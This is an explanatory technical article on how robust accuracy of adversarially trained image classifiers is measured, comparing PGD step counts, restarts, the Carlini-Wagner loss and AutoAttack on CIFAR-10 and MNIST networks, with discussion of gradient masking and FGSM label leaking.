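# Do adversarially trained classifiers stay robust under more PGD steps and Carlini-Wagner attacks?

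## How attacks measure robustness and why the result is an upper bound

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. Researchers have proposed many defences since then, and other researchers soon broke most of them. Adversarial training is one of the few that lasted. During training, an attack generates altered pictures against the network, and the network trains on them so that it learns to label them correctly too.

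Robust accuracy is the usual measure of how well an adversarially trained network resists attack. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every alteration the attack tried. This number depends on the attack as well as the network, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. A network with 50% robust accuracy under a short attack may score lower under a longer one, or under one that searches differently.

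### The budget and the min-max problem

Attacks need a limit on how much they can change an image, because an unrestricted attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. Under the usual limit, as stated in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an altered image $x'$ counts as an adversarial example for $x$ if the network misclassifies it and the distance between the two images is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The distance is most often the $\ell_\infty$ norm, meaning the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker can change every pixel value at once, each by at most 8. Papers also write this budget as 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

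Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't obey such a rule. They defend it by arguing that it is precise enough to test, and that a network which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the budget into a training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

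Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images and their labels. The loss $L$ is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the inner maximization, the attacker tries to find the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the trainer tries to choose weights that keep the average loss low even under those perturbations.

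If the inner maximum could be computed exactly, a small enough value would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network. Nobody can do this for networks of useful size, because the loss is a jagged function of thousands of pixel values. Adversarial training therefore runs an attack to find an altered image that approximately maximises the loss, then updates the weights on that image. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this update when the maximiser is exact and the function is smooth. Neither condition holds here, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily.

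### How PGD searches

The simplest attack on the inner problem is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this step would be the best possible attack. Real losses are nonlinear, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may no longer raise it 8 units away.

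Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the distance each pixel value moves per step. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original. Implementations also keep every value within the range of a valid image. PGD-20 means 20 steps. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves a pixel value by the same amount however small its gradient is, unless the gradient is exactly zero, in which case the value doesn't move.

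PGD can start at the original image or at a random point within the perturbation budget. A restart is a new run from another random point, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Each restart adds a full run of computation, so 20 runs of 100 steps need 2,000 gradient computations per image.

The number of steps and the step size together limit how far the search can travel. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 at $\epsilon = 8$, and their hardest PGD test used 20 steps of the same size. Suppose the random start puts one pixel value at −8 relative to the original, and the loss is highest with that value at +8, a distance of 16. Seven steps cover at most 14, so the search can only reach +6. Twenty steps can cover up to 40, so the search can reach +8 even if some steps go in the wrong direction.

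If the starting values are uniform over the range, one in eight begins more than 14 away from any given edge, too far for PGD-7 to reach. A run that begins at the original image avoids this problem because each edge is only four steps away. PGD-7 is therefore a usable attack, but it can't reach the whole allowed set from every starting point. Even when a point is within reach, the attack must still move in the right direction, which is harder to find and depends on the loss.

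### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the label "CW"

PGD fixes the budget and asks how much damage fits inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, posed the problem the other way round and searched for the smallest change that causes an error. Their attack solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

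where the first term measures the size of the change and $f$ measures how far the network still is from the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants. They compared seven candidates for $f$ and built the attack on one that uses the logits $Z$, the scores a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this objective falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target class wins by a margin. Cross-entropy, then the most common suggestion in the literature, did worst of the seven objectives. The best and worst objectives differed by a factor of three in the quality of their adversarial images.

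The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack keeps the image close to the original but never causes an error, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. In their comparison of objectives they used 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps for a single image and target. Their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%.

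The part that adversarial-training papers mostly borrowed is the loss. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, the CW loss is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. If "cat" scores 9, "dog" 7 and "truck" 1 for a picture of a cat, the CW loss is −2, and the attacker has to gain 2 points. PGD can climb this loss as easily as it climbs cross-entropy.

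Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss for the rows marked "CW" in their results, with 30 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *MemLoss* (2025), an adversarial-training paper, also tests with 40 steps of PGD on the CW loss. In this literature, a label such as "CW-40" or "CW-100" usually means 40 or 100 steps of PGD on the CW loss within a fixed budget. Some papers still use the name without a step count. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) lists "C&W" beside PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and cites the original attack, but readers can't tell from that label alone which search produced the number.

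The original Carlini-Wagner attack returns a distance for each image, while PGD on the CW loss returns a pass or fail at one budget. The distances can be converted to pass or fail results by counting the images whose smallest adversarial change exceeds $\epsilon$, but only if both attacks use the same norm. The best-known version of Carlini-Wagner minimises the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ search might find a change with a much smaller $\ell_2$ distance that still breaks the $\ell_\infty$ limit because it moves a few pixels a long way.

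The amount of search also differs, with 40 steps in one case and up to 200,000 in the other. PGD-40 and CW-40 typically share the update rule, the step size and the kind of starting point, and differ only in the loss. Withstanding both is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding two unrelated attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn in general against running many nearly identical attacks.

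### Why the figure can only be too high

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the network isn't robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured by attacks can therefore be too high but never too low, which makes it an upper bound on the true figure. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with mathematical proofs of robustness, which give a lower bound but are far harder to obtain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

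A few hundred or a few thousand random images are enough to measure ordinary accuracy, but random sampling can easily miss worst-case failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Measured robust accuracy can be well above the true value. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 paper on machine learning in voting, let its attacks change every pixel by the full range of 255. An attacker can then replace the image with a completely different one, so the true robust accuracy is 0%. A momentum variant of PGD on cross-entropy still left one network with 16%, entirely because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

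Every attack misses some adversarial examples, so it makes sense to run several and combine their results, which has to be done image by image. Suppose we test ten images, numbered 1 to 10, and the network misclassifies image 10 even without an attack.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy, this attack alone | Robust accuracy, all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 90% |
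| PGD on cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% | 50% |
| PGD on the CW loss | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 50% | 30% |
| A black-box attack | 7 | 80% | 20% |

A paper that reported only the lowest entry in the third column would give 50%. But an attacker can choose a different method for each image, and only images 8 and 9 survive every attack. The black-box attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, looks weak on its own but still lowers measured robustness by ten points. An image broken by one attack still counts as broken when another is added, so the last column can only fall or stay the same.

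Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, made this argument for what he called attack bundling. In his worst case, each of $n$ attacks breaks a different one of $n$ images, so each attack alone gives an error rate of $1/n$, while the pooled error rate is 100%. Running $n$ restarts also amounts to pooling $n$ attacks. Carlini and colleagues observe that, in practice, the strongest single attack often comes very close to the pooled result. But the difference is not always negligible. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured a robust accuracy of 20.44% under their best single attack and 18.50% over all four.

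The rule applies only when the evaluator adds an attack to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. A PGD-100 run with a new random start may fail on an image that PGD-20 broke. A single run can also lose a success if the evaluator checks only the last step and the search has moved back to a correctly classified point. Counting an image as broken if any step of any run succeeds avoids both problems.

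### Three ways to miss

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists within the budget because it takes too few steps, uses a poor objective, or relies on gradients that carry no useful information. Adding steps reliably fixes only the first problem.

Using too few steps is the easiest problem to test for. *MemLoss* reports a typical curve, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 52.23% after 40 PGD steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500. *MemLoss* treats this levelling-off, called saturation, as a sign that the attack is near its full strength and that the gradients are sound. The curve alone shows only that more steps of this size, on this loss, would lower accuracy little further. An attack can also stop improving because its step size is wrong. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off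 below what they reached with a step size that shrinks as progress stalls.

A poor objective is a loss whose gradient leads the search astray, or nowhere, although another function of the same network would lead it to an error. For cross-entropy the algebra makes the weakness visible. Write $p_i$ for the probability the network gives class $i$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

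so the attack pushes towards a blend of all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose now that the network is extremely confident and the correct logit leads the runner-up by 200. The runner-up's probability is about $10^{-87}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. Every term vanishes, the sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays put for 20 steps or 20,000. The CW loss on the same image has the gradient $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$ for the runner-up $i$, with no vanishing factor in front.

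Defensive distillation resisted earlier attacks for roughly this reason. Carlini and Wagner found that the defence increased the average total size of the logits per image from 5.8 to 482, and that gradients through the final probabilities were zero almost everywhere. The CW loss also has a weakness, because it follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead, which may not be the easiest to reach. A targeted attack, which pushes towards one chosen wrong class and then repeats the attempt for others, can help.

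In the remaining case, which is the core of gradient masking, the network has adversarial examples within the budget, but its gradients are useless for finding them. Changing the loss may not help. For example, along one straight line through the image, the loss might rise slightly to a nearby peak on the right. To the left, it might dip and then climb to a much higher peak, still within the budget, where the network gets the label wrong. A search that always moves in the direction of increasing loss goes right and gets stuck at the small peak, however many steps it has left.

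Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, plotted loss surfaces for a network trained against a one-step attack. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further out. A small random move before the gradient step was enough to escape this region, which is one reason to give PGD a random start. Other loss surfaces are rough everywhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows one so "spiky" that plain gradient descent is unlikely to make progress.

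The literature does not clearly separate the second and third causes. Many authors also call the vanishing cross-entropy gradient a form of masking, and the two look alike to an attacker at first. The attacker can distinguish them by checking whether a better loss makes the search work again on the same network.

Masking does not remove adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed this by training a substitute network, attacking it, and using the altered images on the real target. One defence that relied on masking misclassified up to 71.25% of them. Athalye and colleagues found that masking was also common. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 machine learning conference relied on a form of it, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The two that did not rely on it were the adversarial training of Mądry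 and colleagues and a close relative.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to guard against all three kinds of miss. It is a fixed set of four attacks, three gradient-based and one black-box, that needs no tuning and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. It became the standard test after 2020, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

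## The first PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, then attacked them with more steps, more restarts and the Carlini-Wagner loss. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was at most 50% under PGD, and later attacks using 500 gradient computations per image brought it within one percentage point of AutoAttack's figure. On MNIST, robust accuracy started above 90%, and new attacks kept lowering it for almost four years.

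### CIFAR-10 under 7 and 20 steps

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network, a common design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The network came in two sizes, one ten times as wide as the other. After ordinary training, the wide version classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% under PGD-20 with a budget of 8. Training against PGD-7 lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under the same PGD-20 attack more than tenfold.

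| Attack on the wide PGD-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |
| 30 steps on the CW loss | 46.8% |
| PGD-7 images made on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |

Increasing PGD from 7 to 20 steps, with the same step size and loss, made the network misclassify 420 more of the 10,000 test images. This probably happened partly because seven steps can move an image only a limited distance. The network was trained on PGD-7, so testing it only with that attack would have overstated its robustness by at least four percentage points. The narrower network's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 47.1% to 43.7%.

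The attack using the CW loss was slightly weaker than the one using cross-entropy despite running for ten more steps, so vanishing cross-entropy gradients evidently weren't a large problem here. The CW attack may still have fooled the network on some images where PGD-20 failed, but Mądry and colleagues didn't report accuracy against the two attacks combined, so the table doesn't show whether it did.

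The CIFAR-10 results also can't show where accuracy stops falling as PGD steps increase. The paper stopped at 20 steps because other settings "didn't offer a significant decrease in accuracy", and it listed no restarts for CIFAR-10. Other researchers' attacks on a related network later provided the evidence for a plateau on this dataset.

The last row of the table is also reassuring, because it suggests that the network's own gradients were useful to the attacker. An attacker who works on a copy of the network has less information than one who has the network itself, and should do worse. Here the attack from the copy did worse by 14 points with the same number of steps. If the network's own gradients had been useless, the copy might well have produced the stronger attack. The choice of training attack can also matter a great deal. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images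 scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

### Steps and restarts on MNIST

The MNIST network is much smaller, with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the budget is 0.3, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget on the same scale. People can still read most digits after such a change because the originals are nearly pure black and white. Training used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 from a random start. The trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 95.6% under FGSM. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly and 6.4% under FGSM.

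For this network Mądry and colleagues varied steps and restarts separately, so the two effects can be pulled apart.

| | 1 run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| PGD-100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with a single run and by 1.1 points with 20 restarts. Going from one run to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points at 40 steps and by 2.5 points at 100. Making both changes lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the 4.2-point sum of their separate effects, so longer runs and restarts seem to have found mostly different errors.

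Using 20 restarts found more adversarial examples than lengthening the run from 40 steps to 100, but it multiplied the computation by 20 rather than 2.5. A fair comparison would set 20 runs of 40 steps against one run of 800, which the paper doesn't include. The table does show that a single run of PGD-100 had not exhausted the search, since 19 more runs with identical settings fooled the network on another 2.5% of the test set.

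From a clean accuracy of 98.8%, PGD-40 made the network misclassify a further 5.6% of the test images, while PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts raised that to 9.5%. The shorter attack therefore missed about two fifths of the errors that the longer one found, a larger difference than the headline accuracies suggest.

The distance the shorter run could travel is less obviously a problem on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black and can't go below 0, so their allowed range is only 0.3 wide, and 40 steps are enough to cross it. Distance can still matter for the grey pixels at the edges of a stroke, since a mid-grey pixel has an allowed range 0.6 wide.

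Switching to the CW loss didn't strengthen the attack here either. After a single 40-step run, accuracy was 94.0% with the CW loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. It was 93.9% with a version of the CW attack that continues until a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 50. A targeted attack was slightly stronger than these single 40-step runs, reducing accuracy to 92.7%.

### The case for PGD as a near-complete gradient attack

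Mądry and colleagues claimed that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients, not just the attacks they tested. They called attacks of this kind first-order attacks, and compared the idea to cryptography, where a proof of security usually covers only attackers with limited computing time.

The claim rests on experiments with the loss surface, which ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a different random point, and recorded the loss at each step. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The runs ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks levelled off at a much lower loss than ordinary ones.

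They then repeated this on a far larger scale, starting PGD from 100,000 random points for five images from each dataset and letting every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the runs reached different peaks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them were close to perpendicular. Between two end points, the loss dipped and then rose again, but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

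So the loss surface seems to have many separate local maxima of nearly the same height. If that is right, it hardly matters which one an attack finds, and a better gradient method would gain little. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD.

They also said what this leaves open: there could be isolated peaks with a much higher loss. A little arithmetic shows how much room there is for them. Suppose a fraction $p$ of starting points leads to such a peak. The chance that 100,000 independent runs all miss it is

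$$(1-p)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-100{,}000\,p}$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 3 in 100,000. For these ten images, then, the experiment is good evidence against any high peak that attracts more starts than that. It says little about rarer ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if a run could find a peak only when 20 particular values began in the correct half of their range, about one start in a million would qualify.

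Ten images is also a small sample. On MNIST, 20 restarts changed the outcome for 2.8% of the test set at 40 steps, so five images picked at random would include none of those about 87% of the time. Runs with similar losses can also end in different labels. If only two classes are in contention, a probability of 0.51 for the correct one gives a cross-entropy of 0.67 and a correct answer, while 0.49 gives 0.71 and an error. Those two losses would look almost identical on a histogram. The tight clusters are therefore compatible with the gains from restarts.

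The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected those to be weaker because they work with less information. This held for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST.

### The public challenges

Along with the paper, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They published the code and the architecture but kept the weights secret until late 2017, so the first entrants had to use substitute networks to make adversarial images. After releasing the weights, they ran a second leaderboard for attacks with full access to the networks.

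The leaderboard figures are for the challenge networks, which were trained with the same recipe as the networks in the paper's tables but have different weights. Under a single run of PGD-100, accuracy was 91.8% for the paper's MNIST network and 92.52% for the challenge network. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 45.8% for the paper's CIFAR-10 network and 47.04% for the challenge network. Combining the two MNIST series would wrongly suggest that extra restarts weaken the attack, since accuracy would rise from 89.3% at 20 restarts to 89.62% at 50.

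Croce and Hein later tested a CIFAR-10 and an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. The earlier results they list for comparison are 47.04% and 89.62%, both of which come from the leaderboards, so these were evidently the challenge networks. That makes it possible to follow one set of CIFAR-10 weights from the first white-box entry to AutoAttack:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 challenge network | Robust accuracy |
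|---|---|
| PGD-20 on the CW loss | 47.76% |
| PGD-20 | 47.04% |
| PGD-100 on the CW loss, 5 restarts | 45.82% |
| PGD-20, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| PGD-100, 5 restarts | 44.83% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The Distributionally Adversarial Attack, a variant of PGD by Tianhang Zheng and colleagues, led the leaderboard in August 2018. The PGD-100 rows use a step size of 2, which is a quarter of the budget and the same as in the original training.

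Running PGD-20 with ten restarts instead of one lowered accuracy by 1.83 points. Five runs of PGD-100, which need 500 gradient computations instead of 200, lowered it by another 0.38 points. AutoAttack lowered it by a further 0.79 points, or 79 of the 10,000 test images. In total, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 43.1 points from the 87.14% measured on unaltered images. PGD-100 with five restarts produced 98% of that reduction (42.3 points), and a single run of PGD-20 produced 93%.

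Croce and Hein's results are also a fairly direct test of the conjecture about gradient attacks. When they added momentum and their shrinking step size but kept cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts, accuracy fell from 44.83% to 44.56%. A targeted gradient attack with a different loss lowered it to 44.28%. Some gradient attacks therefore beat PGD on this network, but only by about half a point. Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, lowered accuracy to only 53.10% on its own.

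PGD thus gave a good estimate of this network's robustness, which is modest by later standards. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, the network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) ranks tenth for CIFAR-10, with 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images. Its training used 20 million extra synthetic images.

The MNIST leaderboard has a longer tail:

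| Date | Attack on the MNIST challenge network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD-100 on the CW loss | 93.04% |
| November 2017 | PGD-100 | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD-100 on the CW loss, 50 restarts | 89.71% |
| November 2017 | PGD-100, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on logit differences, with the best target class | 88.85% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
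| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

Fifty restarts lowered accuracy by 2.90 points on the first day, and everything researchers tried over the next four years lowered it by only another 1.62. Restarts also reduced the difference between the two losses from 0.52 points to 0.09. The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

The MNIST network's accuracy under attack fell only slightly, from about 89% in 2017 to 88% in 2021, but PGD found a much smaller share of the errors than it did on the CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST network classifies 98.53% of unaltered digits correctly, so the best attack, which reduced accuracy to 88%, made it misclassify another 10.53% of the test set. A single run of PGD-100 had caused 57% as many errors (6.01% of the test set), and PGD-100 with 50 restarts had caused 85% as many. On the CIFAR-10 network,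 PGD-20 alone found a larger share of the errors than either.

A second oddity is that, on MNIST, the best attack submitted before the weights were released did almost as well as a single PGD run with full access to them. That attack, AdvGAN, trains one network to generate perturbations against another. It reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%, and PGD-100 reduced it to 92.52%. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the best attack without the weights left accuracy at 63.39% and PGD-20 with them left it at 47.04%.

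The clearest sign of a problem with the network's gradients came from Square Attack, which doesn't use them. It tries random changes to an image and watches how the network's scores respond. In Croce and Hein's test, it reduced accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries per image. PGD-100 with fifty restarts had left accuracy at 89.62%, even though it needs 5,000 gradient computations per image, each of which takes more computation than a query. The other three attacks in AutoAttack, which all use gradients, fooled the network on only six images that Square Attack had missed. An attack without gradients shouldn't beat one that uses them unless the gradients are partly misleading or missing.

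### Threshold filters on MNIST

The MNIST network is small enough for a person to look through most of its weights, and Mądry and colleagues did so for the challenge networks. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, only three did anything. Each of those had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time and computed

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

where $x$ is the pixel value, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants the network learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For positive $\alpha$ the output is zero until the pixel exceeds the threshold $t = \beta/\alpha$, and then it rises. The first layer had in effect turned the picture into three copies, each with a different cut-off for brightness.

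Thresholding is a sensible defence against the attack the network trained on. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter still outputs zero and the change has no effect on later layers. More generally, with threshold $t$ and budget $\epsilon$, the filter outputs zero for every pixel darker than $t - \epsilon$, even after an attack. The filters also seem to fit the training budget rather closely, because MNIST accuracy dropped steeply once Mądry and colleagues allowed changes slightly larger than 0.3. The decline was smoother on CIFAR-10.

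Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image, so thresholds alone didn't make the trained network robust.

But a filter that outputs zero across a range of values has a gradient of zero there. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, this does no harm for a black pixel, since no allowed change could have affected the filter's output. It becomes a serious problem when the attacker uses a different norm.

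Under the $\ell_2$ norm, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. With a budget of 4.5, they could turn 20 black pixels completely white, because $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, and each of those pixels would cross the threshold. PGD misses this attack because the gradient through the filter is zero at a black pixel, so gradient steps don't brighten it. A random start helps little, because a budget of 4.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by only 0.16.

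Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD under this norm, with a step size large enough to cross the allowed set, and found no adversarial examples even at a perturbation size of 4.5. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this as a sign that the network "retains significant resistance" to such changes. They also noted that perturbations of this size could confuse a person, which should have warned them that the attack probably wasn't working. A network that keeps answering "9" when the picture no longer clearly shows a 9 isn't robust in any useful sense.

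The later version of the paper withdraws that reading. It cites work by Bai Li, Lukas Schott and their colleagues, who had found that PGD overestimates this network's $\ell_2$ robustness, and it adds a test with a decision-based attack, which needs no gradients. This attack starts from an image the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only moves that preserve the wrong label. With 2,000 steps, it showed that the network was far more fragile than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained one. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the threshold filters were masking the gradient.

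The same filters may explain the trouble within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. A grey pixel with value 0.3, on the edge of a stroke, can range from 0 to 0.6. If the threshold is again 0.5, brightening the pixel to 0.6 would switch the filter on, which might help the attacker. But five out of six random starts put the pixel below 0.5, where the filter gives no gradient. A restart offers another chance to land above the threshold, and a random search that tries the largest allowed changes can jump straight there. This would explain why restarts help on MNIST and why Square Attack succeeds. The mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated, because another of the three filters, with a lower threshold, could still supply a gradient for that pixel.

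### An independent test in 2018

Athalye and colleagues included the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues among the nine defences they examined in 2018. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, they reported an accuracy of 47% for adversarial training, so the much longer attacks did not contradict the published claim. Under the same limit, the accuracy of four other CIFAR-10 defences in the study fell to 9% or less.

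Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not cause obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their attacks succeeded some of the time, as expected on a network that has usable gradients and makes real errors. Mądry and colleagues had also already run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Under these checks, masking is likely if one-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones, if attacks that don't use gradients succeed more often than those that do, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It is also likely if allowing larger perturbations doesn't increase the success rate, or if attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail on some images.

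This conclusion has held up well for the CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from the 47.04% on the challenge leaderboard to 44.04%, and gradient-free attacks were all much less effective than gradient-based ones.

The verdict doesn't extend as easily to MNIST. When a defence had been tested on both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues attacked it only on the larger one, so they never attacked the MNIST network. By their own criteria, that network had problems. PGD under the $\ell_2$ norm kept failing as the budget grew, and Square Attack later did better than PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The original $\ell_\infty$ results gave only a slight sign of this. FGSM images made on a network with a different architecture reduced accuracy to 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for FGSM on the network's own gradients, a difference of just 20 images in 10,000.

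Athalye and colleagues added two caveats to their conclusion. Adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and training only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gives limited protection under other measures of distance. For the second caveat they cite Sharma and Chen's *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017). The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes to all the pixels, so, like $\ell_2$, it lets an attacker change a few of them by far more than 0.3.

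## Networks trained with one-step or few-step attacks

PGD-7 training is slow because each batch needs seven gradient computations for the attack and then one more to update the weights. A one-step attack would remove most of this computation. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, a one-step attack, at a budget of 8. These networks are the clearest example of a weakness that shows up under attacks with more steps.

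### FGSM training and label leaking

| Network and training attack | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM column looks suspicious even without the PGD test. The wide FGSM-trained network labelled 95.1% of the attacked images correctly but only 90.3% of the originals, so the attack must have corrected at least 480 of the network's mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

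An attack can help in this way if its perturbation carries information about the correct label. FGSM's perturbation does, because FGSM computes it from the gradient of the loss for that label. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) describes this effect, called label leaking, as a shortcut in which the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation.

Suppose the gradient tends to put faint diagonal stripes on cats and horizontal ones on trucks. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly 8, which adds the stripes at full strength, so a network that recognises the stripes no longer needs to recognise cats. Because the weights also determine the gradient, training can make the stripes easier to tell apart. This doesn't work against PGD, which computes a new gradient after each small step. If the first faint stripes make the network more confident, the next step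 removes them.

The training loss does not reveal that FGSM training has failed. For the narrow network, the average loss on its training images was 0.0115 with FGSM training and 1.11 with PGD training. The measured value of the min-max objective was about a hundred times lower with FGSM because the inner maximization had stopped working.

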